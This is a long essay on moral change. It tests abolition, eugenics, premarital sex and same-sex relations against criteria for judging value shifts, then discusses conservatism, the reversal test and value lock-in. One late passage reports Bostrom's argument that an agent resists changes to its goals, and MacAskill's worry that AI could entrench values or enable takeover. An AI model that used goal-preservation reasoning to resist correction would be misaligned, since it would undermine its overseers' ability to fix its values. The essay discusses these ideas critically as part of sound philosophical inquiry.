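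Debunking a value usually lowers people's confidence in it without eliminating it, and philosophers disagree about how people should act on a value they only partly believe in. Suppose Daniel is 90 per cent confident that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for its own sake. He reads an evolutionary explanation of this belief, and his confidence falls to 60 per cent. He is on a jury that could impose a harsh sentence that will deter nobody. On one approach, called My Favourite Theory, he should act on the moral view he finds most credible. That is still the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so he should vote for the sentence, as he would have before reading the explanation.

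On another view, he should treat moral uncertainty like any other risk and weigh the stakes. Suppose the sentence is worth +1 if wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and −2 if they don't, because it would then be pointless cruelty. Before he read the explanation, the sentence had an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so he should have voted for it. Afterwards its expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so he should vote against it, although he still thinks it is probably deserved.

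Dale and Saad report that this second approach is often considered the default. One advantage is that evidence about a value's origin can change what people do before it completely changes their minds. But the approach needs numbers such as +1 and −2 to compare how much is at stake under two different moral theories. A believer in desert might say that letting a guilty man off lightly is a grave injustice and should count for more than 1, and nobody has found an agreed scale for settling that disagreement.

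## Four historical changes put through the tests

If the tests are good, some changes that nearly everyone now welcomes should pass and some that nearly everyone regrets should fail, based on evidence people had at the time. Britain's abolition of slavery and America's enthusiasm for eugenics are useful cases for checking this. Educated, public-spirited people led both movements and thought they were reducing suffering. The growing acceptance of premarital sex and of same-sex relations is a different kind of case, because people still disagree about whether these changes were good.

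### British abolition

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships before he became an Anglican priest. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was already deeply religious as a captain and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists began to challenge it.

The Sentience Institute studies the abolitionists for lessons about ending animal farming. Its chronology includes the Somerset case of 1772, in which a judge ruled that a master could not force an enslaved man out of England. In 1787 a small committee, mostly Quakers, began to campaign against the slave trade. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts that within a few years Britain was full of pamphlets, poems and sermons about the trade's horrors, and people of all classes were boycotting slave-grown sugar.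 A conservative backlash against the French Revolution then stalled the movement. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. The 1833 act paid slave owners £20 million but paid nothing to the roughly 800,000 enslaved people it covered, most of whom had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

Hanson says the new argument that changed people's minds about slavery is very hard to find. He has a point, since Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, denounced the ownership of human beings, and the French jurist Jean Bodin attacked slavery in 1576. The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed the historian Christopher Brown and reports his view that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but nobody before the British sustained a moral campaign against it. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such campaigns to have started independently.

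The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also doubts that arguments ended slavery. Both sides accepted the Golden Rule, for example, but disagreed about what it required. She thinks people still learned something. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast episode mostly about the United States, she describes slaveholders who sincerely believed that enslaved workers were better off than free workers in the North. People could debate that forever, but enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not move south in any numbers to be enslaved. Anderson thinks moral principles are ones that everyone living under them could accept, so each escape, and each tool that enslaved people broke, was evidence that slavery did not meet that standard.

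The British had similar evidence. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, Gelien Matthews counts the revolts in Barbados (1816), Demerara (1823) and Jamaica (1831) among the causes of emancipation, and says that abolitionists cited revolts to support their demands. The British public also learned facts about the trade itself. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson collected records of how many sailors died on slave ships, and a 1788 print showed how tightly traders packed their captives. A Bristol merchant may have known all this in 1750, but a Manchester weaver probably didn't. So Hanson could be right that there was no new argument but wrong that nobody learned anything.

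To judge a moral change without assuming the answer, *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) tests whether it came from a process of learning. Anderson names two such processes: reducing bias, and "experiments in living", in which people try out new rules and see whether they can live with them. As an example of bias, the Marquis de Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once but thought most enslaved people should wait decades for theirs, and Anderson can see no other reason for the difference. Britain's apprenticeships look like the same mistake. As for experiments in living, *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried free labour after slavery, and how freed people's disputes over its terms shaped ideas of what freedom meant. Apart from Haiti's, these experiments came too late to justify Parliament's decision, though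 they could confirm it.

Her account has weaknesses. She draws much of it from one historical change; also, animals and small children have gained legal protection without organising any resistance. She treats hundreds of thousands of people acting together as very strong evidence, but crowds of that size have supported persecution too. The refusals of enslaved people seem much better evidence than the number of people who signed petitions against slavery.

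### Did the economy change?

Abolition would pass the test of changed circumstances more easily if slavery had stopped being profitable. The historian James Walvin, also in History Today, says there is now a general consensus that Britain acted for economic reasons, a view that goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). But The New York Review of Books describes evidence against this view from the historian Seymour Drescher. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade reached peaks in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after 1807. Britain led the world in plantation production and could have come close to monopolising the slave trade, which was becoming more valuable when Britain gave it up.

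Industry may have mattered in another way. The working paper *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) matches about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery from 1788 to 1833 to 9,134 parishes. To separate the effect of industry from other local differences, it uses coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. Parishes that industrialised petitioned more. Manufacturers were the largest group among the identified signatories of an 1806 Manchester petition, and they signed earlier than others.

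Self-interest may partly explain this, but probably not fully. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to slave plantations, compared with 30 per cent of MPs with merchant interests, 15 per cent of the gentry and 7 per cent of the nobility. But if only interest mattered, nobles should have been friendlier to abolition than merchants, and they were, if anything, less friendly. Manufacturers also talked more about harm and fairness, even in speeches on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that manufacturers voted as they did because they wanted free trade. They conclude that industrialisation gave power to people who already had values opposed to slavery and little to lose by ending it.

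If they are right, Britain's values changed partly because people who already held different values became more prominent. New factories in Manchester could help explain that change, but they don't justify it, because they did not alter what slavery was like in Jamaica. The same is true of the American Revolution and its aftermath, which Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, uses to explain why the campaign began in the late 1780s. Abolition therefore probably fails the test, but this doesn't count much against it, since people can have good reason to correct an old error when nothing relevant has changed.

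Abolition does better on the test for fads. Status played some part. *Moral change* (Ying, 2024) discusses Kwame Anthony Appiah's argument that a desire for honour helped turn ordinary people against slavery, and notes that honour also keeps the killing of women legitimate in Pakistan, so this motive doesn't show whether a cause is good. But the campaign came back after the French Revolution made reform embarrassing in the 1790s, which gave people who had joined only to be fashionable good reason to stay away.

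Endorsement depends on whom we ask. Enslaved people had been rejecting slavery for as long as it had existed, and most planters never stopped defending it. For everyone else, the campaign roughly tested whether people would approve of abolition once they were informed. More than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition within months of the campaign's start, which suggests that many Britons would have condemned the trade earlier if someone had told them about it. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, reports Kitcher's view that revolutionary moral changes may not be justifiable from the standpoint people hold beforehand. If so, the test of endorsement would tend to reject the largest changes. Abolition was perhaps less revolutionary than it looks, since Britons already thought it wrong to kidnap a neighbour and only had to apply that to more people.

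As for fitness, abolition did not threaten Britain's growing population. In the sugar colonies, however, enslaved people died faster than they had children, and their numbers fell by more than a tenth between 1807 and 1834. The fitness floor would have counted against slavery in Jamaica but not in the United States, where the enslaved population grew quickly, though population growth is a strange reason to prefer one system of slavery to the other.

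### Eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human heredity. By the 1910s the idea had admirers as different as Theodore Roosevelt and John Maynard Keynes. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. By 1920 about fifteen American states had passed one, and surgeons had performed roughly 3,200 operations.

The number of forced sterilizations rose after *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Carrie Buck became pregnant as a teenager and later said that her foster parents' nephew had raped her. Her foster parents had her committed to a Virginia institution for "epileptics and feebleminded", which already held her mother. The institution chose her to test the state's new sterilization law. Her lawyer, a former member of the institution's board, called no witnesses. The Supreme Court ruled against her by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell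 Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The third generation was her baby, Vivian, who later made her school's honour roll.

American surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Germany's 1933 law, which resembled an American model, led to about 400,000 sterilisations. Eugenics lost respectability after the Second World War, partly because of what the Nazis had done in its name, but sterilisations continued in the United States. North Carolina carried out most of its roughly 7,600 sterilisations after 1945, and several states kept their laws into the 1970s.

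Suppose a conscientious state legislator runs the tests in 1920, without knowing what we know now.

**Changed circumstances.** Her eugenicist colleagues argue that medicine and charity now keep alive many people who would once have died young, while educated couples have fewer children. Biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, and the psychologist Henry Goddard has announced that "feeble-mindedness" follows them as a recessive trait, which a person shows only if both parents pass on the gene for it. So the reformers can say that they share their parents' concern for healthy children and are applying it to new conditions and knowledge. On its face, eugenics passes this test more convincingly than abolition did.

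She could still ask whether the new beliefs are well supported. The anthropologist Franz Boas published doubts in 1916, and the following year the geneticist Reginald Punnett, who favoured eugenics, published an awkward calculation. Let q be the share of all copies of the gene that are the harmful kind. If people mate at random, q² of them show the trait. If none of those people has children, then after n generations

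qₙ = q₀ / (1 + nq₀)

Suppose 1 person in 100 shows the trait, so that q₀ is 0.1. To reduce this to 1 in 100,000, q must fall to about 0.0032, which takes 306 generations, or more than 8,000 years. The decline is slow because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, whom surgeons would have no reason to sterilise. A eugenicist could reply that the first generation alone would reduce the number of cases by 17 per cent. That would be true if Goddard were right about heredity. He was wrong, but few people could have proved him wrong in 1920. The legislator therefore has grounds to doubt the policy, but not to reject it firmly.

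**Signs of a fad.** California had about 3 per cent of the American population but performed about four fifths of the operations. As with tonsils in England, the differences between states seem to reflect the enthusiasm of local officials more than the medical condition of patients. But petitions against slavery were also unevenly spread, so uneven spread alone can't distinguish the two movements. Counting arguments as Strimling does wouldn't help her either, since eugenicists also argued that they were preventing suffering.

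**Endorsement.** The reformers' earlier selves would mostly have approved, because they already valued health, thrift and kindness. Many Catholics would have objected, and hardly anyone had asked the people in the institutions what they thought.

**Process.** The reformers had read widely, argued freely and could have changed their minds at any point, so they meet Christman's and Ammann's conditions. Taylor's comparison doesn't help, because each side can accuse the other of a confusion. Eugenicists thought their parents had confused kindness with sentimentality, and their critics thought eugenicists confused poverty with heredity. Anderson's concern with the bias of powerful people applies much more clearly, since the people who wrote the laws had no fear of the operation, while those who faced it lived in institutions they couldn't leave and had no part in the decision.

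Some people noticed this at the time, without modern genetics. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a sterilisation bill in 1905. Courts struck down New Jersey's law in 1913 and New York's and Michigan's in 1918, largely because the laws applied to people in institutions but not to similar people outside them.

**Fitness** was the eugenicists' own test, so it was the least likely to stop them. America's population was growing, so the policy passes if fitness is only a minimum requirement, and someone who makes fitness the goal might even demand eugenics. Hanson's argument is uncomfortably similar, since he also worries that comfort has weakened selection. He is talking about cultures rather than individuals' genes and doesn't propose sterilising anybody, but his diagnosis alone doesn't rule that out. Anchoring values in human nature does a little better, since most people want to be able to have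 children, though most also favour their own families over strangers in institutions.

### Premarital sex

*From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014), by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner, reports that about 6 per cent of American women in 1900 had had sex before marriage by the age of nineteen, compared with about 75 per cent a century later. Attitudes changed later than behaviour. In 1968 only 15 per cent of women had a permissive attitude to premarital sex, although about 40 per cent of nineteen-year-old women had experienced it. By 1983 the figures were 45 and 73 per cent.

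In their model, the change comes from better contraception. Parents can teach a daughter to be ashamed of premarital sex, but this takes time and effort. The daughter weighs the pleasure against the shame and the risk of a pregnancy that would damage her prospects. Churches and governments save parents some of the work by adding to the stigma. Better contraception cut a sexually active unmarried girl's chance of becoming pregnant from about 70 per cent in 1900 to under 30 per cent in the early 2000s.

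Suppose that one more lecture on chastity deters one daughter in a hundred. Lecturing 100 daughters then prevents 0.7 pregnancies when the risk of pregnancy is 70 per cent, but only 0.28 when the risk is 28 per cent. The lecture takes the same effort but prevents 60 per cent fewer pregnancies, so parents give fewer lectures and the stigma fades. In the model, parents also teach less shame when a pregnancy would do their daughter less harm, and the economists argue that this is why poorer families taught less shame.

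This change passes the test of changed circumstances almost perfectly, because the new circumstance bears directly on what the stigma was for. The stigma seems to have responded to other risks too. The economist Andrew Francis argued in 2013 that penicillin, by making syphilis far less dangerous, encouraged riskier sex in the 1950s, before the pill was on sale. If people still held the underlying value, we would expect acceptance to stall when a new danger appeared. The psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues found that 29 per cent of American adults in the early 1970s thought premarital sex was "not wrong at all". The figure was 42 per cent in the 1980s and no higher in the 1990s, when AIDS was killing many people, and then rose to 58 per cent by 2012. The pause is consistent with that expectation, though many other things happened in those decades that could also have affected attitudes.

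But births outside marriage rose from about 5 per cent of American births in 1960 to about 40 per cent. If the stigma existed to prevent them, it seems odd to say that people needed it less. The model can account for this. In 1900, 6 women in 100 ran a 70 per cent risk of pregnancy, which gives about 4 pregnancies. A century later, 75 in 100 ran a 28 per cent risk, which gives 21. The risk to each of these women was lower, but there were five times as many pregnancies. So the change passes if V belongs to each family, which cared about its own daughter, but seems to fail if V belongs to the whole society and society cared about the number of fatherless children. People who valued chastity for its own sake will say that it fails either way.

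Behaviour changed before approval did, which counts against a fad. If two in five young women had had sex before marriage when only 15 per cent of women accepted it, some people must have been condemning in public what they did in private. There was an earlier hint of this in Alfred Kinsey's 1953 report, where about half of the married women had had sex before their weddings, although his sample was far from representative. Some of the later rise in approval may therefore have come from people becoming more candid.

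A mother in 1900 who learned that her granddaughters would have reliable contraception might well have objected less to sex before marriage, unless her objection was religious. Nickel's work on evangelicals and African Americans suggests that whole communities could answer differently. The process left most people free to disapprove and to act on their disapproval. Still, Ying complains that philosophers treat moral history as a series of solved problems and overlook how living by one value means neglecting another. George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz gave a good example in 1996. Men had once felt obliged to marry a woman they had made pregnant. When contraception and abortion became widely available, men felt less obliged, and women who wanted children or rejected abortion lost a form of protection without having much say in it.

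American fertility also fell from about 3.6 children per woman in 1960 to about 1.7 in 1976. But married couples' use of contraception explains much of the drop, and people who accept premarital sex can still have large families, so accepting premarital sex probably passes the floor test.

### Same-sex relations

When the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, first included a question about homosexual relations in 1973, about 11 per cent of adults said they were "not wrong at all". By 1990 only about 13 per cent said so. Figueroa and Fouka cite a rise in approval from 20 to 60 per cent between 1990 and 2020, on a somewhat looser measure. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who said gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 64 per cent in 2023 and was still 64 per cent in 2025. Support for same-sex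 marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and was 68 per cent in 2025. Republicans account for most of the recent fall, and their support for same-sex marriage dropped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025.

There are several explanations for the long rise.

New knowledge is one possible reason attitudes toward homosexuality changed. Hanson doubts it, because some past societies were already open about homosexuality. But people in the 1950s had a more specific belief, that homosexuality was a mental illness. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave standard personality tests to 30 gay and 30 straight men, and experts who saw the results couldn't tell which men were gay. American psychiatrists removed homosexuality from their list of disorders in 1973. This is the kind of detail Hanson asks for, but it doesn't fit the timing very well, since public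 opinion hardly moved for almost twenty years afterwards.

Personal contact fits better. About a quarter of Americans in 1985 said that a friend, relative or colleague had told them they were gay, and about three quarters said so in 2013. Gay people might have been more likely to tell those who were already tolerant, so in 2018 the sociologist Daniel DellaPosta checked this using a survey that had interviewed the same people repeatedly. Those who knew a gay person in 2006 had moved further towards supporting same-sex marriage by 2010 than those who didn't.

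AIDS may have started the process. Raquel Fernández, Sahar Parsa and Martina Viarengo (2019) argue that the epidemic gave gay people strong reasons to come out and organise, and found that approval rose more in states with higher rates of AIDS. This is a problem for the test of changed circumstances, because a circumstance caused the change but people weren't applying their old values to it. In our example of wariness towards strangers, more disease meant more wariness. By the same reasoning, a deadly sexually transmitted disease should have increased disapproval, and at first it may have done. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought gay relations should be legal fell from 43 per cent in 1977 to about a third in the mid-1980s. Over the longer run the disease seems to have had the opposite effect, because it led people to find out which of their neighbours were gay.

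Jim Rutt's main reply to Hanson on The Jim Rutt Show is that acceptance of gay people follows from principles Americans already held. If all men are created equal, and one sets aside the prohibitions in Leviticus, gay people should have full rights. Hanson answers that such arguments may persuade people inside a culture, but he wants to stand outside it and ask where it ends up after many of them. As with new rules for marriage, the new practice hasn't been through selection, however well it fits a deeper goal. He allows that reasoning from a deeper goal can still turn out well. Nobody had experience with nuclear weapons, but people could sensibly infer from a general wish not to die that we shouldn't set them off.

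Hanson's point concerns whether a change is safe for the culture, and Rutt's concerns whether people had a reason for it, so both could be right. But Rutt's argument depends heavily on setting aside Leviticus, and a believer who keeps it is not inconsistent. Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal, also drafted a Virginia bill that would have punished sodomy with castration instead of death. We could probably have persuaded him that his principle went further than he thought, but the same argument might not have persuaded a devout contemporary.

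The last explanation is fashion, which could account for the speed of the change and the recent reversal. People also conceal disapproval. In a 2013 experiment by Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson, people who answered by a method that hid their individual replies were 67 per cent more likely to object to an openly gay manager than people who answered directly. They were also 65 per cent more likely to say that they weren't heterosexual, so some people were still hiding their sexuality because of the old stigma. The fall since 2022 looks more like people taking cues from their party, as in Macy's experiment, than like a fad collapsing, because a fad should have faded among Democrats as well.

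Fitness has little to say here. Gay people are a small minority, and some of them raise children.

### The verdicts

The table gives the result of each test. "Split" means people who lived before the change would have disagreed even after learning the facts. A question mark means a reasonable person could reach the opposite verdict from the same evidence.

| Change | Changed circumstances | Not a fad | Endorsed by earlier holders | Sound process | Fitness (floor) |
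|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Fail? | Pass? | Split | Pass | Pass |
| Eugenics, as of 1920 | Pass? | Fail? | Split | Fail | Pass |
| Premarital sex | Pass? | Pass | Split | Pass? | Pass? |
| Same-sex relations | Fail? | Pass? | Split | Pass? | Pass |

The fitness and endorsement tests don't separate abolition from eugenics. The changed-circumstances test ranks eugenics above abolition, and the test for fads favors abolition, but on little evidence. Of the process tests, only Anderson's version separates the two, because the reformers in both movements had thought for themselves.

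Even her version has to be applied carefully, because people who object to a change can be wrong. Slaveholders bore much of the cost of abolition and objected loudly. Holmes defended sterilisation by comparing it with compulsory vaccination, which also overrides people's objections. But the slaveholders had newspapers and seats in Parliament, which heard their objections before deciding against them and gave them £20 million in compensation. People who oppose vaccination can usually vote, campaign and sue, and the officials who impose it generally get vaccinated themselves. Carrie Buck didn't get a fair hearing, because her lawyer was working for the side that wanted her sterilised.

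The legislator of 1920 could have applied this test with what she knew, so in that sense it doesn't depend on hindsight. But she would have had to choose it from the five, and we chose it knowing the answer. Suppose a separate coin toss decided whether each of the five tests passed each change. Any one test would have a 1 in 4 chance of passing abolition and failing eugenics. The chance that at least one of the five would do this is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76 per cent. So one test sorting the pair correctly is weak evidence that it works. Anderson also developed her method partly by studying abolition, so it could hardly have failed there, which makes eugenics the fairer trial.

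Hindsight also affects who we think should have had a say. It seems obvious now that Buck should have, but to many educated people in 1920 it seemed just as obvious that the "feebleminded" couldn't judge their own interests. People today disagree in the same way about animals and human embryos, which can't speak for themselves. A better trial would fix the wording of the test now, apply it to a change that is still under way, and see how people later judge the result. That could take a long time, since North Carolina did not repeal its sterilisation law until 2003, 96 years after Indiana passed the first one.

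## Whether to impose a constraint, and how

An investigator who can't tell whether a past change was good can leave the question open, but a society deciding whether to allow a new one can't, because doing nothing also has consequences. A strict society will block some good changes, as Parliament blocked the abolition of the slave trade for more than fifteen years, and a lax one will allow some bad ones, as American legislatures did with compulsory sterilisation.

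Suppose a town council reviews proposed changes in the town's values, such as what its schools teach about obedience. A bad change costs the town 1 unit a year until people reverse it. Blocking a good change also costs 1 unit a year, until someone proposes it again and succeeds. If g is the share of proposals that are good, the expected cost of each proposal is

cost = g × (share of good changes blocked) × B + (1 − g) × (share of bad changes admitted) × A

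where B is the total cost of blocking a good change and A is the total cost of admitting a bad one. In town 1, half the proposals are good and every mistake lasts 10 years, so A and B are both 10. Town 2 is the same, except that 80 per cent of its proposals are good. In town 3, half the proposals are good, but bad changes last 50 years because they are hard to reverse.

| Evidence the council requires | Good changes blocked | Bad changes admitted | Cost in town 1 | Cost in town 2 | Cost in town 3 |
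|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 |
| A little | 10% | 50% | 3.0 | **1.8** | 13.0 |
| A moderate amount | 30% | 20% | **2.5** | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| A lot | 60% | 5% | 3.25 | 4.9 | **4.25** |
| Total ban on change | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The council should be more lenient where good changes are common and stricter where bad ones are hard to undo. It should agree to a single proposal if the chance that the change is good exceeds A / (A + B). This threshold is 50 per cent in the first two towns and 83 per cent in the third.

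But refusals can also be hard to undo. If the third town has to wait 50 years to reconsider a good change that its council blocks, every loss is five times as large as in the first town, and a moderate requirement is best again. So the permanence of bad changes supports a strict rule only if people can reconsider a refusal sooner than they could reverse a bad change.

I invented these numbers, and people disagree most about g. Hanson, who thinks selection no longer weeds out bad changes, would set it low, while someone who sees the last three centuries as mostly progress would set it high. They can't settle this by counting the good changes, because they would first have to agree on which ones were good.

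### A presumption against change

G. K. Chesterton argued that reformers should bear the burden of proof. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagines a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would refuse until the reformer could explain what the fence was for, and then he might allow its removal.

Under this rule, people have to understand a value before they drop it, but they don't have to agree with it. That should reduce both kinds of error, because someone who knows what a custom was for can better judge whether it still works. The rule is less helpful when nobody knows what the custom was for. The families who scraped and washed manioc couldn't have explained why each step mattered, but nobody can explain a pointless custom either, so people who keep every custom they don't understand will keep useful and pointless ones alike.

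G. A. Cohen, who argued that principles ultimately rest on no facts, also defended a kind of conservatism. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, supports "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a village could pull down its handsome old chapel and use the stone to build a slightly better one. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would build the new chapel, whereas Cohen would be inclined to keep the old one. He thinks people can cherish a thing as that particular thing, or because of their own relation to it, and not just for how much value it has.

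Some of a society's values, such as a tradition of hospitality, may be worth keeping in this way. But Cohen's bias protects only what is valuable, and he didn't extend it to injustice. So people have to decide which of their values are good before they can apply it, whereas a presumption was supposed to help them when they couldn't tell.

Other philosophers accept many of Cohen's judgements but explain them differently. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that people who want to maximise value can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value, as the admirer of Lincoln's pen does. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a psychological explanation, which is that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of little value, and losing them is painful. If this is the reason to keep an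 old value, the reason weakens as the people attached to that value die. It might justify letting old people keep their customs, but not making young people adopt them.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to resist changing it, whether or not the goal is good, because the agent will do more to achieve the goal later if it still has it. This is why Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him a murderer.

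But a slaveholder can use the same argument to avoid ever coming to care about the people he enslaves. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) suggests a way to resist it. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks that is best. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she has Bostrom's reason to protect that goal. But if she is trying to do whatever is best and would be willing to switch, she has more reason to protect her ability to discover that she is wrong.

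### Keeping values open

John Stuart Mill thought people needed freedom to make such discoveries. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society should allow different "experiments of living" as long as they don't harm others. Anderson borrows this idea for her account of moral learning. Mill agreed that customs are evidence of what people have learned from experience, but he thought that their experience may have been too narrow, or that they may have misinterpreted it. A custom that suits most people may also not suit someone with an unusual character. And even when a custom is good, a person who follows it only because it is the custom doesn't use her own judgement.

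Mill's experiments in living make mistakes less harmful. If six friends set up a household without private property and it fails, they can move out, and their neighbours have learned something without losing much. The argument is weaker when the experimenters have children, who didn't volunteer, or when a norm works only if nearly everyone follows it.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns that advanced AI could let a government or company make its values permanent, even if they are mistaken. AI agents could copy themselves exactly and never die, and if they served a single ideology that had spread everywhere, no rival would be left to replace it. He wants humanity to make as much moral progress as possible before anything like that happens. Ideally, there would be a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what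 a good society would be before doing anything irreversible.

A reviewer in Prospect approves of relying on "meta-values", such as openness to argument, rather than on any particular view of politics, sex or religion. But these are values too. A devout community may think that open debate endangers its children's souls, and a long reflection would require it to tolerate that danger. MacAskill calls this difficulty the "lock-in paradox", because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

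People may also still disagree after a long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who start in the same place and walk 10 metres in different directions will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. They think most people have hardly begun to reflect. Much of today's agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal, and some of it comes from pressure. In 1890, after the American government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

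More recently, MacAskill (2025) has treated the long reflection as only one possibility. *Better Futures* uses the word "viatopia" for any state from which society could guide itself to a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He expects such a state to have little risk of catastrophe, many moral views and many options still open. He also argues that, in teaching AI systems, a decent method of moral reasoning is an easier target than a decent set of moral views. People or machines with a slightly faulty method may be able to correct it, while those with slightly wrong views will probably want to keep them. This is the best argument for protecting the process by which values change instead of the values themselves.

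### Hanson's reply

In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two ways values could stop changing. A power with stable values could take over the world and suppress everyone else's. Or many groups could compete, with nobody in charge, until the fittest values became the most common.

Hanson doubts that the takeover is likely. He argues that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable, since cities and nations can last for centuries and their values still change a lot. It isn't enough to take over the world either, because biologists until recently thought of individual bacteria as immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. He thinks MacAskill must be assuming that one AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, a scenario Hanson has long been sceptical of.

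Hanson's main objection is that any organisation strong enough to make the whole world pause and reflect, or to limit competition between nations, could also impose its own values permanently. He expects values to converge much faster under such an organisation than under competition. He also doubts that reflection would help much, because he doesn't think expert deliberation has caused much of the change in values so far.

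Hanson is right about the danger of the enforcer, and *Better Futures* takes this danger more seriously than the passages he quotes suggest. MacAskill warns there that a single AI project with a large lead could end in autocracy, and he wants several companies or democratic countries to share power. Hanson prefers competition, but MacAskill had already pointed out that a society can have more children or grow richer than its neighbours without being morally better. Competition may delay lock-in and still favour bad values in the meantime.

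### The reversal test

People who oppose a change may have good reasons, or they may just prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of reliability and price. Some of the customers already had much more reliable service than the rest. Of these, 60 per cent chose to keep what they had, and only 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. Of the rest, 58 per cent chose to keep their unreliable service, and only 6 per cent chose the more reliable one.

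Bostrom and Ord propose a check for this bias, which applies to anything that can go up or down:

1. Someone thinks it would be bad to raise a quantity, such as human intelligence.
2. Ask her whether it would be good to lower it.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she believes that the present level is better than those on either side. She should explain why.
4. If she can't, she has reason to suspect that she is biased towards the status quo.

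They reason that only a few of the possible levels can be better than the levels just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of those few.

Opponents of a change can have good answers to the test. Evolution may have tuned the current level, as it probably did with the size of the heart, although what suited our ancestors may not suit us now. Switching may take too much money and effort, which is why the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement. The change might also risk large losses for small gains. And some opponents pass easily because they want a change in the opposite direction. Michael Sandel objects to parents designing their children's genes, but he seems to think parents already have too much influence, so the test gives no reason to suspect him of this bias.

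Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to account for the drawbacks of switching. Suppose a run of bad harvests is about to make a town's people less generous, and its schools prevent this by teaching generosity with lasting, irreversible effect. Years later the harvests recover, and the townspeople are about to become more generous than ever. If it seems absurd for the schools to now teach some selfishness to bring them back to the old level, the town probably had good reason to teach generosity even without the bad harvests.

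The reversal test has a special problem when the thing that changes is a final value. Suppose Daniel cares about waste at a level of 50 and uses his present values to compare the people he might become. The Daniel at 50 will always do best, because the ones at 40 and 60 will make choices he disagrees with. This result comes from judging every level by the values he holds at 50, not from a bias. So the test works only if he judges his concern about waste by his other values, for example by asking whether more or less of it would make his family happier.

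Some philosophers think the test is too hard on people who prefer things as they are. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that it can be fully rational to prefer something because it already exists and is valuable, as Cohen does. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way to meet their burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that an inborn preference for the status quo probably has some lasting adaptive value. Even if it does, an inclination that is useful on average, as the taste for sugar once was, doesn't show that any particular change is bad.

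### The feeling that morals are declining

Many people support limits on change because they think morals are getting worse. The historian Livy thought so about Rome two thousand years ago. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) analyses 177 survey questions about whether people had become more or less moral, put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said morality had declined, and they were no more likely to say so in 2019 than in 1949. Surveys of another 354,000 people in 59 other countries gave a similar result.

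If morality had been declining for 70 years, people's reports of how those around them were currently behaving should have got worse over that time. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions that pollsters had asked Americans in at least two surveys, ten or more years apart. Some asked whether people had been treated with respect the day before, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. The answers, from 4.5 million people in total, hardly changed between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation.

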